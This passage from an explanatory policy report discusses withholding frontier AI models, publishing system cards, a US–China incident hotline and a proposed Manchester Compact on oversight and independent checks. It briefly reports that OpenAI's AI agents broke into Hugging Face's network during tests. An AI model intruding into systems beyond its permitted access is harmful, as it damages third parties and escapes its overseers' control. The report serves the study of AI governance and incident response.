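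The example assumes that nobody improves the safeguards. A delay is more useful if the company spends it strengthening its security or fixing the model. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also limited internal use of its most sensitive models to restricted groups of computers. These steps could reduce risks that a later release date alone would not.

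Withholding models also leaves outside scientists with less to study. The Amazon report about Fable 5 reached the government within three days of the model's release. Thousands of users try things a small team of testers would not think of, and independent researchers can run their own benchmarks. If a company keeps a model internal, only its staff and the evaluators it admits can do this work. The UN panel would then base its annual report on public models much weaker than the ones causing the greatest concern.

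Companies could publish more about these models without releasing them. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview when it announced that it would not release the model to the public, but by then its staff had been using it for six weeks. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to assess risks when internal use begins, which would produce information sooner. An international scientific body could specify what a summary for outsiders should contain, including the model's abilities, known faults and uses within the company.

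### The US–China hotline and the Manchester Compact

Governments opened two diplomatic channels in late 2026 that could deal with some of these problems. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the steps in his November essay.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington told them otherwise. But the company has to detect the incident and report it to its government before that government can warn another. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests, and did so after Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion.

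The hotline is for responding to incidents, so it would affect a release only if one of the governments then intervened. Scientists could make it more useful by agreeing on what counts as an incident and which technical details to send. With a broad definition, officials might receive so many reports that they stop paying attention, but with a narrow one they could miss an early sign of trouble.

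On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, but its members decide by consensus and its declarations don't bind them.

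The independent checks could matter most for releases. The British institute has already led joint tests with other countries and examined unreleased models, so it could help design the checks. Governments would have to settle who gets access, what result is bad enough to justify a delay, and who can enforce one. They would also have to decide when the checks begin, because checks that began only when a company prepared to launch a model would have missed OpenAI's research prototype.
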